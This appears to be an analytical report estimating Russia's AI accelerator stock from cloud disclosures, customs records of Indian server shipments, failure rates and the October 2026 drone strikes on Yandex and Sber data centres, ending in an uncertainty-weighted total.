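Cloud providers have to say which chips they rent out, because customers choose by chip model. Selectel's list of H100s and H200s is therefore good evidence that it has some. The list does not show how many, and a provider can rent the same card to many customers in turn.

Providers publish growth rates. Cloud4Y (2026), a Russian cloud provider, cites a Selectel manager as saying that monthly revenue from GPU servers tripled in the first nine months of 2025. CNews' *Large and Medium-Sized Businesses Quadruple Spending on GPU Servers in a Year and a Half* (2026) reports a similar finding from another provider, Reg.oblako. The article on Kiselev's commentary reports that Russian cloud GPU consumption was 507 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, or about six times as high.

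Multiplying the 10,000 chips of early 2025 by any of these rates would be a mistake, because revenue also rises when prices rise or when customers start using idle chips, and growth from a small base looks large. The type of chip also matters. The most widely used GPU among the Russian companies in the survey that the Kiselev article cites was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card that has less than a tenth of an H100's speed and is left out of a count of data-centre accelerators.

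Some cloud growth only moves demand from one owner's hardware to another's. According to Cloud4Y, MTS AI moved all its training and inference (running finished models) to the cloud and avoided spending more than a billion roubles on its own equipment. At the middle prices above, a billion roubles would buy about 190 H100s, slightly more chips than MTS had in Grom. Adding an estimate for MTS AI to one for its cloud provider would count this capacity twice.

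Server makers' announcements are evidence of even smaller numbers of GPUs. The Russian manufacturer Yadro has announced that its servers support Nvidia's H200 and a newer-generation card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. www1.ru reports successful tests with up to four H200s, so Yadro or a partner had at least four of them and at least one Blackwell card. "Support" means only that the server works with the card, so the announcement doesn't show how many such systems Yadro has sold, if any.

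Servers labeled as Russian can contain foreign chips. The Insider reports that manufacturers assemble even the servers on the government's lists of domestic products from foreign parts. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* gives the example of the Delta Sprut XL, a Russian-made computer that uses smuggled AI chips. Analysts can use these products to help identify which chips reach Russia, but adding "domestic" servers to a count of imported accelerators would again count some hardware twice.

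On 26 March 2026, Sber's GigaChat team submitted its model GigaChat-3.1-Ultra to MERA, a Russian benchmark for language models. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) lists "32 x NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3". This version of the H100 goes into eight-chip servers with fast direct links between the chips, so 32 chips would fill four servers.

The 32 H100s were probably used to test the model, not to train it, because the entry lists them alongside the test's batch size, random seed and software versions. The number is also plausible for running the model. GigaChat-3.1-Ultra has 702 billion parameters, which take up 702 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Nine H100s could barely hold them, while 32 have 2,560 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for the text that the model is processing. The entry shows that Sber's team could use 32 H100s in March 2026, but not that Sber owned them or that they were in Russia.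 They probably were in Russia, since Sber has plenty of money and its own data centres.

### Who gains from a large or a small number

Companies' strongest reason to keep chip counts secret is to protect their suppliers. Dobrynin writes that Chinese and Indian companies are wary of selling to Russia because they fear being sanctioned themselves. Drone attacks have added a reason to hide where the chips are and whether they still work. A few days after the October strikes, Vojnović reported in *What the Russians Fear Most Has Just Happened* (2026) that neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether its supercomputers were damaged. Yandex later disclosed that it had permanently lost about 3 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Customers would have noticed that loss anyway, but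 outsiders cannot easily check whether a supercomputer is damaged.

A new decree may make owners even less willing to declare capacity. *The Order Putin Gave After Ukrainian Drones Began to Hit a Key Sector* (Stan, 2026) describes the decree, which requires private data-centre owners to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity to help keep the country's IT infrastructure running. An owner who declares less capacity might have to reserve less. The decree dates from around the start of November 2026, so it cannot have affected the two counts from early 2025.

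Investors and the state, however, reward disclosure. Gref announced his spending figures at AI Journey, a conference in Moscow where Vladimir Putin had just set out his plans for Russian AI. A company can show commitment by announcing a large sum in roubles without exposing a supplier. This may be why Sber publishes its AI budget but not its chip count. The incentive to announce a large sum also means that the budget probably uses a broad definition of AI, which is another reason to favour the lower half of the conversion's range.

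Companies that want public support or more customers have reason to stress a shortage. In November 2024, representatives of Sberbank and T-Bank said Russia lagged behind OpenAI and Google because it lacked computing power and sites for large data centres, according to www1.ru's *Reasons Named for Russian AI's Lag Behind OpenAI and Google* (2024). The managers who forecast a need for 70,000 chips work for companies that sell data-centre services, and a low current total makes the need look more urgent. The warning in CNews' *GPU Servers Are Becoming Scarce Because of Demand for AI* (2026) comes from Gigant, which supplies computer equipment. Buyers sounded calmer when CNews Analytics interviewed them between July and September 2026, and most wanted balanced systems for running models rather than the largest GPU clusters.

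Company statements can be accurate even when the company has a reason to mislead. Sber's recruiting page was meant to impress applicants, yet its figure of 1,900 GPUs matches the known machines. The shortage is probably real too, since independent reporting also describes it. The bias seems to come mainly from which measure a company chooses to publish. Chip counts are more likely to be too low than too high, while spending figures are more likely to overstate accelerator purchases than to understate them.

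### Sber's interest in Chinese chips

In May 2026, during Putin's visit to Beijing, Gref said on Russian state television that Sber hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese-made processors. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* notes that he did not name a specific chip, and describes Huawei's Ascend 950 family as the most likely candidate. Huawei was aiming to make 750,000 of the 950PR version in 2026, but manufacturing problems limited its output. ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth, so Sber would have to compete with China's largest technology companies for the chips.

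Gref's statement suggests that Sber could not get as many Nvidia chips as it wanted at an acceptable price, but it does not mean that the bank had run out. He spoke of running GigaChat, and Huawei's 950PR is designed mainly for inference. If Sber ran GigaChat on Chinese chips, it could keep more of its Nvidia chips for training, which is harder to move to new hardware. Huawei's training version, the 950DT, was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

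Tom's Hardware describes Sber's hardware as a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian products. Mironenko reports that nobody in Russia bought expensive GPUs ahead of the sanctions, so the "stockpiled" Western chips are probably the V100s and A100s in the two Christofari machines, plus whatever Sber has since obtained through intermediaries. At the top of the conversion's range, Sber would have bought 26,000 H100s in 2025 alone. With that many, it would have less reason to queue for Huawei's chips, so the statement is slight evidence against the highest estimates.

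There are other explanations for Gref's interest. Dobrynin reports that at the end of 2024 Putin told the government and Sber to deepen cooperation with China on AI, and the head of a state bank would be expected to support that policy during a presidential visit. Cost may also matter. CNews' *IT Holding T1 Tests More Than 20 AI Models on Alternatives to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the alternatives the Russian group tested could cut the cost of inference severalfold. With savings like that, Sber might want Chinese chips even if it had plenty of Nvidia's.

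## What trade records show about imports

A server bought abroad usually leaves a customs record somewhere, even if the buyer keeps its chip count private. The best of these records show that one Indian exporter sent Russia 1,111 AI servers between April and August 2024. If each server held eight H100s, the shipments contained 8,888 chips, with more than five times the combined AI speed of the six machines Russia had listed by 2021. The records are less useful for 2025 and 2026 because Russian customs data have become much less complete.

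### What the records contain and who can see them

For each shipment, a trader declares a product code, a description of the goods, their quantity, weight and value, the sender, the receiver and usually the country of origin. Nearly all countries take the first six digits of the code from the same international system, so an analyst can compare one country's exports with another's imports. The description is free text, so some traders give the exact model and its processors, while others write little more than "computer equipment".

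Russia closed its detailed trade statistics in 2022, but companies such as ImportGenius and NBD still compile and sell records of individual shipments. Early in the war, Reuters bought records from three such providers and found that the declared value of Russia's semiconductor imports had "risen sharply" since the invasion, according to The Moscow Times. But the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 per cent. Both could be right if buyers were paying far more for fewer chips, but if the number of chips fell by 70 per cent, prices would have to more than triple for the total value to rise. The dollar value of imports is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips.

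Partner countries also record their trade with Russia, so an Indian export to Russia appears in India's data even if Russia publishes nothing. These records became more useful in 2025. The Insider's *Russia's customs service starts concealing import data on sanctioned goods* (2025) reports that Russian data for that year lack shipments in 180 categories of technically complex goods, mostly electronics and industrial equipment. Importers seemed to be operating as before, so the customs service had probably stopped entering these shipments in its database. An analyst comparing 2024 with 2025 in the Russian data could mistake the gap for a collapse in trade.

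### Why product codes do not isolate AI chips

The 1,111 servers fall under code 847150, which covers processing units for computers, including both ordinary web servers and machines with eight H100s. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* cites the Russian business outlet RBC's figure of 35,000 servers delivered to Russia in 2024, so the 1,111 would be about 3 per cent of that number. Their share by value would be much larger, but an analyst who sees only the totals can't tell a few AI servers from many cheap ones.

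Accelerators shipped outside a server are even harder to find. They are usually declared under a code for computer parts that also covers memory modules, motherboards and cases, so analysts have to search the descriptions for model names or article numbers. The Insider did this for drives from the Taiwanese manufacturer Adata and found that at least 15 per cent of the imported drives belonged to two product lines designed mainly for servers. The method depends on honest descriptions. If the customs papers for MSU-270 used the same invented brand as its procurement papers, a search for "Nvidia" would miss the whole machine.

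The data on components also look incomplete. The Insider puts Russia's 2024 imports of processors from Intel, AMD and Altera at only 13 million dollars. If Russian firms assembled just 10,000 servers that year, with two processors in each, the recorded imports would come to 650 dollars per processor, even with nothing left for desktop computers. The best server processors cost several thousand dollars. Morales, in *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*, reports that Russian companies dispute the recorded fall in 2024 imports.

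### The Shreya shipments

The best-documented case comes from Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024), which The Edge Malaysia (2024) republished in full. The exporter, Shreya Life Sciences, is a Mumbai drug company that started in Moscow in 1995 and began selling computer hardware to Russia in September 2022. Bloomberg used data from ImportGenius and NBD to trace 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers that Shreya sent to two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, between April and August 2024. Bloomberg valued the servers at $300 million.

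An XE9680 holds eight accelerators, so the shipments contained at most

1,111 × 8 = 8,888 accelerators.

The records list H100s for 998 of the servers, or 7,984 chips. The accelerators in the other 113 are unknown, and Dell also sold this model with A100s. If all 113 held A100s, the shipments would total about 8,270 H100-equivalents, only 7 per cent less than 8,888.

A larger doubt is whether every server arrived with all eight chips, but the price suggests that they did. 300 million dollars for 1,111 servers is about 270,000 dollars each, and Bloomberg's own average is 260,000. Eight H100s at 30,000 dollars each would cost 240,000, slightly less than the price of the server. That price would be very high for a server with four chips and implausible for an empty one. For a rough comparison, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes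 an American court case involving an alleged order from October 2023 for 750 servers at 170 million dollars, or about 227,000 each. The buyers were supplying China, and 600 of the servers contained restricted chips.

Shreya's price is about half the $500,000 assumed earlier for a server that Sber bought in 2025. That assumption included a share of the network's cost and a markup for intermediaries, while a customs value covers only the cross-border sale. Even so, a Russian company that bought in mid-2024 may have got more chips for its money than the earlier calculation implies.

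The US government has given a much smaller figure for Shreya's trade. It sanctioned Shreya and Main Chain on 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg's report (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers*, 2024). OFAC (2024), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, described hundreds of shipments since 2023, including AI servers, worth "tens of millions of dollars" in total. Even if Shreya had shipped only servers, 20 to 99 million dollars would buy between 77 and 380 of them at 260,000 dollars each.

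| Basis for the count | Servers | Accelerators at eight per server |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC's "tens of millions of dollars", if all of it went on these servers | 77 to 380 | 600 to 3,000 |
| Shreya's servers with H100s specified | 998 | 7,984 |
| All XE9680s that Shreya sent to Russia, April to August 2024 | 1,111 | 8,888 |
| All XE9680s that India imported from Malaysia, March to August 2024 | 1,407 | 11,256 |

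Bloomberg's count is more credible than OFAC's total because it is based on individual records with model names, and Indian import data support it. India received enough of these servers from Malaysia to supply all of Shreya's exports, and the shipping documents for at least 834 of the units bound for Russia list Malaysia as the country of origin. OFAC did not need a complete total to justify sanctions. It may have counted only the shipments it could document itself, or used data that ended before most of the servers had left India.

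None of the companies involved has publicly disputed the count. Shreya did not respond to Bloomberg or the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, and Main Chain did not respond either. Dell said it stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and acts against distributors who break the rules. Nvidia said it works with its partners to ensure compliance. These statements could both be true even if the servers reached Russia through resellers. An Indian official said the country's exports complied with its own laws, which does not rule out the shipments because India has not joined the Western sanctions. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* still included Shreya at the end of December 2025.

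The records do not show who uses the servers. Main Chain is a wholesaler that registered in January 2023, and The Insider names it among six companies that handle more than half of Russia's imports of storage devices. It evidently buys for other companies, so the H100s could have gone to Sber, a cloud provider or a government agency. The records also do not show whether the H100s were installed in one large cluster or dozens of small ones, which greatly affects training capacity.

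Some of the servers may also have been re-exported, most likely to China, where the United States also restricts sales of H100s. Large-scale re-export seems unlikely because Chinese buyers could get them from Southeast Asia without going through India and Russia. If most of the servers stayed in Russia, the March 2025 count of 10,000 graphics processors in Russian data centres is almost certainly incomplete. Shreya's shipments would account for all but about 1,100 of them, yet the machines listed in 2021 already had 5,900.

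### Other figures from 2024 to 2026

Shreya shared its Mumbai address with a second exporter, Hayers Infotech. According to Bloomberg, the two companies had sent Russia $434 million worth of high-tech goods since February 2022. Subtracting the $300 million for the XE9680s leaves $134 million. If that had all been spent on XE9680s too, at $260,000 each, it would add about 515 servers and 4,100 chips. The real addition is probably far smaller, because these exports included other equipment. Shreya's first shipment, for example, was assorted computer hardware worth $755,333.

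The Insider has published several totals from Russian customs data, but none of them is for accelerators alone. Russia imported $21 million of motherboards in 2024 and $14 million of Taiwanese components for Yadro's servers between January and July of that year. Two Serbian companies supplied more than $160 million of electronics in 2023 and 2024, from brands including Intel, Cisco and Logitech. Logitech is best known for mice and keyboards, so that total is not a measure of AI chip imports.

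The American enforcement cases with GPU counts that Gerut describes concern China. In one, prosecutors said that smugglers had shipped 400 A100s there between October 2024 and January 2025, and that authorities had stopped another 50 H200s. Her figures for Russia cover ordinary components. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them originally from the United States. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on export controls, told Gerut that most investigations take years and that cases linked to China get top priority. The absence of a prosecution over GPUs for Russia would therefore be weak evidence that deliveries had stopped.

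### The reported collapse in 2026

In November 2026, CNews published figures from the vendor Kodik suggesting that deliveries had nearly stopped. The number of GPU servers reaching Russia through parallel imports (goods that Russia admits without the trademark owner's consent) had reportedly fallen from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times had grown from two months to six.

Kodik's figure for 2024 is plausible, since Shreya alone sent about 220 servers a month, which would come to roughly 2,700 over a full year. The figure for 2026 is harder to believe. Even on the mildest reading, deliveries would have fallen by 90 per cent, from 1,000 to 99. At eight chips per server, Russia would have received fewer than 800 accelerators this way in 2026.

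Vendors have an interest in talk of scarcity because customers who expect a six-month wait may order earlier, pay more or accept a substitute. The headline on Kodik's figures was about Russian businesses looking for new supply channels. Vendors also know about their own deals and those their customers mention, but they may not know about purchases that a state bank or a ministry arranges privately. Gigant attributed the scarcity it warned of to rising demand for AI, so its warning, which CNews carried in October, does not confirm a collapse in deliveries.

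Evidence about imports in general provides better support. Parallel imports of all goods fell to 20.9 billion dollars in the first eleven months of 2025, from 37.9 billion a year earlier, according to figures from the Russian trade minister reported by UNITED24 Media (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) attributes the decline to tighter government controls and disruption at the borders. In May 2026, Russia's trade ministry removed about two dozen computer brands from the list of permitted parallel imports. ServerNews' *Russian Authorities Plan to Simplify Imports of IT Equipment for Data Centres* (2026) reports that this hit data centres especially hard and that by October the government was working to change the order.

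The ministry's order also makes Kodik's numbers harder to interpret. Servers from delisted brands no longer count as permitted parallel imports, but they may still enter the country. If Kodik counted only permitted imports, part of the fall it reported could be due to this reclassification.

Server prices have also risen, which Antipov (2026), in *Nvidia Servers for Russian AI Rise in Price to a Million Dollars*, attributes to foreign restrictions and a worldwide shortage. A million dollars is almost four times the average price in the Shreya records, although some of the difference may reflect newer chips. At a million dollars each, 300 million dollars would buy 300 servers instead of 1,111. The higher price also halves the earlier estimate of how many chips Sber's 2026 budget could buy, from 22,000 to about 11,000.

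Sber's budget is also the best reason to doubt that only tens of servers arrived. Even ninety-nine servers at a million dollars each would cost about 7.5 billion roubles, roughly 2 per cent of the 350 billion that Sber alone planned to invest in AI in 2026. Sber had previously spent about 16 per cent of its AI money on accelerators, according to the earlier rough estimate. It may have cut that share because it could not find the hardware, or it may have turned to Chinese chips, but it would have had the money and the motive to find suppliers whom Kodik doesn't know.

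Figures for the whole server market are little help in estimating imports of GPU servers. Egorshev reported for CNews in July 2026 that Russian server sales had grown by 30 per cent in a year, to 180 billion roubles, while the number of servers delivered had not changed. The extra money went on more expensive memory and drives. GPU servers are such a small part of the market that their deliveries could have fallen sharply without visibly changing the total.

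Imports of GPU servers have probably fallen substantially since 2024, given prices, delivery times and new restrictions. Kodik's figure of "tens" seems too low for all routes combined, and a few hundred servers in 2026 would fit the evidence better. No itemised count comparable to Bloomberg's supports this estimate, so it is a judgement.

### Errors that inflate or deflate the count

Double counting can easily make a total too high. The same XE9680 server can appear as an Indian import from Malaysia and again as an Indian export to Russia. Adding the 1,407 imported servers to the 1,111 exported ones would give 2,518 servers and more than 20,000 accelerators, over twice the most that Shreya could have delivered. Trade records can also overlap with other sources. Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs may include many of the chips that Shreya shipped, so a national estimate should not simply add the two.

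Relabelled goods can also make trade records overstate what arrived. www1.ru's *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"* (2026) describes components with altered firmware that buyers can hardly tell from genuine ones without laboratory tests. This is a bigger risk for loose components from unknown sellers than for the Shreya servers, because shipping documents for the servers' import into India name two Dell subsidiaries as the buyer and the supplier.

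Missing routes, by contrast, lower the count. Bloomberg's figure covers one exporter for five months, and India was only the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, after China. Scaling up the Shreya count by India's share of that trade would be unreliable, because the share covers everything from microcontrollers to machine parts, and AI servers may follow different routes. The commercial databases also have gaps, which have widened since Russia dropped the 180 categories from its data.

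Some shipments appear in the records under false descriptions. Iranian Shahed drones, for example, entered Russia as "motor boats", according to The Insider. An AI server declared as an ordinary one would still count towards the total for its product code, but a search for its model would miss it. Analysts can instead look for an implausibly high price or weight, if the trader declared those honestly.

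The count of 8,888 for the Shreya shipments is more likely to be too high than too low, because it is correct only if every server was full and stayed in Russia. Across all of Russia's imports, this error is probably much smaller than the undercount from missing routes and false descriptions. The 7,984 chips identified as H100s in the records are therefore best used as a low estimate of what arrived between the invasion and August 2024. No equally solid figure exists for the two years after that.

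## Installed chips and working chips

The TOP500 and customs records show what owners had or bought, and some of those chips have since stopped working. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones also hit the two sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which account for almost three quarters of the AI speed that Russian companies had listed by 2021. All three machines went out of service, and apparently no restart had been announced by early December. How much of this hardware will return to service depends partly on a dispute over smoke damage.

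### How quickly accelerators fail

Russian owners publish no failure rates for their chips, so an estimate has to use a foreign one. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Those 220 failures equal 1.3 per cent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year.

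This rate is probably too high for the A100s in Russia. Meta counted interruptions, and some of the chips may have worked again after a reset. The H100s also drew up to 700 watts each, compared with 400 for an A100, and new hardware often fails more at first. The calculation below therefore uses 9 per cent as the high rate and an assumed 3 per cent as the low one.

If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number still working after t years is

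N × (1 − f)^t.

For the 4,728 A100s that Russian companies had listed by November 2021, five years at 9 per cent gives 4,728 × 0.91^5 ≈ 2,950.

| Annual failure rate | Working after five years, no replacement | Half of failures replaced | All failures replaced | Spare chips needed to replace all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,060 | 4,380 | 4,728 | 710 |
| 9% | 2,950 | 3,760 | 4,728 | 2,130 |

The formula assumes a constant rate. In practice the rate tends to rise as hardware ages, and these machines are at the age when large cloud companies usually finish writing off their servers. Lyapunov may be even older, since ServerNews says it started in 2020 and CNews says 2021.

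Failures can also take more chips out of use than the ones that die, because the A100s sit in servers of eight and a large training job usually needs all eight. If failures are random, a 3 per cent annual rate would leave only about 59 of Chervonenkis's 199 servers with a full set after five years, and a 9 per cent rate would leave about five. Even without buying spares, technicians can avoid most of this loss by moving working chips out of incomplete servers. That would give Yandex about 170 full servers at the low rate and 124 at the high one.

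### Spare parts and electricity

In other countries, an owner with a support contract can return a failed chip to the manufacturer or its partner for a replacement. Russian owners lost that option in 2022 and have to buy spares through intermediaries. Replacing damaged chips this way is expensive and could take a long time, IT expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters in a report carried by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

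The thousands of H100s that came through India in 2024 added to Russia's stock, but they could not replace failed chips in A100 servers from 2021, because an H100 module does not fit an A100 server's socket. Meta, which has easy access to chips, keeps tens of thousands of Nvidia accelerators idle in one supercluster to replace chips that fail, according to a ServerNews headline. That is more than the 10,000 graphics processors that Russian data centres reportedly contained in early 2025.

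Electricity is a smaller constraint on the existing stock. Nvidia rates its eight-chip A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts, so all the listed A100s would need less than 4 megawatts, plus cooling. The 1,111 servers that Shreya shipped would need about 11 megawatts at the rating of Nvidia's H100 server. A large data centre can supply that much. Power matters more to an owner who wants thousands of chips at a single site or suddenly has to move a machine. The Moscow Times reported that the Russian AI industry was struggling to secure electricity for expansion even before the October strikes.

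### The strikes of October 2026

Drones first hit Yandex's data center in Sasovo, which houses the Chervonenkis and Lyapunov supercomputers, on the night of 7–8 October. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported a fire, no injuries and a complete halt to operations.

The following night, drones struck Yandex's largest data centre, in Kaluga, which housed none of the three supercomputers. Yandex said the attack had disabled some of the infrastructure there, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) put the loss at "several modules". A third attack, on the night of 10–11 October, took the whole Vladimir site offline, including Galushkin.

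Yandex regularly practised shutting down one of its six large data centres and shifting the work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. But with two sites shut and a third damaged, its cloud platform went into emergency mode, which the industry analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity. Yandex may therefore have had to use undamaged accelerators at other sites to keep its services running, leaving fewer for training.

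On 14 October, drones hit a Sber data centre in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. Sber confirmed the attack, and photographs suggest damage to the building, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The site was still under construction, with completion expected in early 2027 according to The Insider, or in 2030 according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026). The dates may refer to different phases.

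The Balakovo strike probably destroyed few accelerators, if any, since owners rarely install expensive chips in an unfinished building. Sber's best listed machine, Christofari Neo, is in Moscow. Sber said its services were running normally, but a strike on a building that was not yet in use could hardly have interrupted them. The lack of disruption is therefore weak evidence for some Russian commentators' conclusion that the state bank protected its data centres better than Yandex did.

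The Moscow Times estimates that the facilities hit in October held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The figure comes from its own explainer of 12 October, two days before the Balakovo strike, so it evidently covers only the three Yandex sites. It also covers every kind of computing, including web servers and storage, so the sites' share of Russia's AI chips could be quite different.

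Most services were back by 11 November, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months, until about April 2027. That estimate is for the data centres in general, so a supercomputer that Yandex has moved elsewhere could be running sooner. Repairs after such attacks can also take longer. Meduza notes that Amazon was still trying to recover data from two zones in the United Arab Emirates six months after Iran struck its Gulf data centres in the spring of 2026.

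### Did the supercomputers survive?

Four specialists who spoke to T-invariant were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. In the article, which Meduza republished on 15 October, they argued that the data centres' cooling fans can carry soot from a fire into halls that the flames never reach, because the fans draw in outside air, push it through filters and blow it past the servers. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, so particles that settle between the closely spaced contacts on a circuit board can cause short circuits and burn out the board. Other combustion products corrode the metal. Cleaning could take months, according to the article, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. The specialists thought that liquid cooling would offer better protection, but that Yandex was unlikely to have finished installing it everywhere.

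Yandex said on 26 October that its three supercomputers were unharmed, that it had removed them from their old locations and that it would keep using them for its services and for training language models. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) describes this as the company's first comment on the machines since the attacks began. The machines were "now being deployed at new computing sites", according to the statement in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said his ministry had helped Yandex find additional sites, but he did not say whether any were for the supercomputers.

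The specialists understood the cooling system, but nothing in the article suggests that any of them had seen the machines after the fires. They could not know where the smoke went, how well the filters worked or how soon the fans stopped. If the power went off early, the fans would have stopped before drawing in much smoke, and soot cannot short-circuit an unpowered board. Staff could then have cleaned the boards before switching them on again. But corrosion can ruin even an unpowered board weeks after a fire.

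Yandex could inspect every server, so it had far better information. It also had reasons to play down any damage. Bad news would worry customers and investors and show Ukraine that the attacks had worked. KSL reports that an August 2026 decree also lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. Yandex has admitted to other serious losses, although those would have been hard to hide.

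Yandex's own knowledge on 26 October was also limited. The company was still setting up the three machines, which have 472 servers between them. It could have looked for soot and tested individual servers, but since the strikes it had probably not run a whole machine under full load, which is the test that exposes weak connections and chips that fail when hot. "Unharmed" may therefore mean only that the fires did not reach the racks and that the servers passed an inspection.

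The timing favours Yandex's account. Yandex announced the move 18 days after the first strike and 15 days after the last. If the servers had needed months of cleaning, it would have had little reason to start setting them up at new sites so soon. It could have moved them for safety and planned to clean them there, but that would be hard to reconcile with its public statement that they were undamaged.

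A new Linpack run would be the best evidence, since it would show roughly how many chips still work, but Yandex is unlikely to submit a result while it is trying to hide the machines from drones. Customs records could show large orders for A100s or replacement server boards. Satellite pictures could show which parts of a building burned, but not whether soot had reached the electronics inside. A large new Yandex model would be weaker evidence that the chips survived, because the company could have trained it on other chips.

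Nothing published since 26 October settles the question. The November reports are about customers' data and repairs to the data centres, and nobody appears to have published an independent inspection of the supercomputers.

### Two scenarios for the working stock

In both scenarios, the listed machines have lost 10 per cent of their chips to ageing. An annual failure rate of 3 per cent would produce that loss over five years if owners replaced about a third of the failed chips. In the first scenario, Yandex's statement is accurate and all of its remaining chips return to service. In the second, smoke damage has permanently destroyed half of them. The specialists gave no percentage, so the half is an assumption. It allows for the possibility that soot can burn out a server's motherboard but leave its accelerators intact, so that technicians could move them to another server.

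| H100-equivalents in the listed machines | Yandex's machines intact | Half of Yandex's chips lost |
|---|---|---|
| Installed at the end of 2021 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| Working in early December 2026, with Yandex's machines off | 410 | 410 |
| Working after Yandex restarts its machines | 1,480 | 940 |

The dispute doesn't affect the working stock in early December, because Yandex's machines count as zero in both scenarios until they run again. Until then, Sber's two Christofari machines provide almost 90 per cent of the remaining listed hardware. After a restart, the scenarios differ by about 540 H100-equivalents. Yandex might have its machines back within a few months of the move in the first scenario, while in the second, cleaning and repairs could delay even the surviving half until well into 2027. If the smoke ruined everything, the total would stay at 410.

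For Russia as a whole, 540 H100-equivalents is a fairly small amount, about 7 per cent of the 7,984 H100s identified in the Shreya records. It could be a large share of Yandex's training compute, depending on how much newer hardware the company owns.

The sites that the drones hit may also have held newer accelerators, which neither scenario includes. If Yandex had obtained 2,000 H100s and spread them evenly over its six large data centres, about 1,000 would have been in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Those 1,000 would have had almost as much AI speed as the three supercomputers together. Yandex's statement on 26 October covered only the supercomputers, so even if it is accurate, the company may have lost other accelerators, particularly in Kaluga.

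The first scenario seems more likely, perhaps by two to one. Yandex had access to the machines and made a specific claim about all three, whereas the specialists were reasoning from the buildings' design before Yandex made that claim. Some losses beyond normal ageing are still plausible, because Yandex has had to dismantle, move and reconnect hundreds of five-year-old servers and cannot easily buy parts for them.

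## A combined estimate of the stock and its uncertainty

Russia probably had AI accelerators equivalent to about 18,000 H100s in early December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 11,000 to 40,000. This estimate is the report's own, and no government, company or research group appears to have published a comparable total. Documented machines and shipments account for slightly more than half of the central figure. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from imports that left no public record.

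### How Epoch AI estimates chip holdings

Epoch AI estimates the chip holdings of the largest American technology companies from the top down. It works out how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. For instance, Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts' estimates help to divide that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nobody can do this for Russia, because a chip that reaches Moscow through India appears in Nvidia's accounts as a sale to another customer.

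Epoch AI's way of handling uncertainty is easier to borrow. Its estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch allows for a rounding error of up to 50 megawatts in either direction, and for a 10 per cent chance that the figure includes power for cooling and other building systems, which would leave less for the chips. It also uses ranges for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, and for the power each server needs.

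A computer then picks a random value for every input, calculates the number of H100-equivalents and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle result is the median estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90 per cent interval.

Epoch checks its results with different evidence. Its main model, which uses electrical power, put OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, while an estimate from cloud spending gave a median of 1.64 million. Epoch also changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result depends on it. Raising the assumed share of Amazon's chips in Anthropic's fleet from 20 to 80 per cent lowered the estimate of Anthropic's compute by only 15 per cent.

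### The inputs for Russia

An estimate for Russia has to add up separate parts:

installed stock = listed machines + unlisted machines from before the sanctions + documented imports + unseen imports + Chinese accelerators.

Subtracting the chips that don't run gives the working stock. The table's low and high values are meant as the 5th and 95th percentiles of each part.

| H100-equivalents | Low | Central | High |
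|---|---|---|---|
| Machines listed by November 2021 | 1,640 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| Unlisted machines bought before the sanctions | 150 | 400 | 1,150 |
| Documented imports | 6,500 | 8,000 | 8,900 |
| Unseen imports, February 2022 to December 2026 | 2,000 | 7,700 | 30,000 |
| Chinese accelerators | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| **Installed stock** | **10,400** | **18,200** | **44,200** |
| Not working in early December 2026 | 3,400 | 2,900 | 3,400 |
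| **Working stock** | **7,000** | **15,300** | **40,800** |

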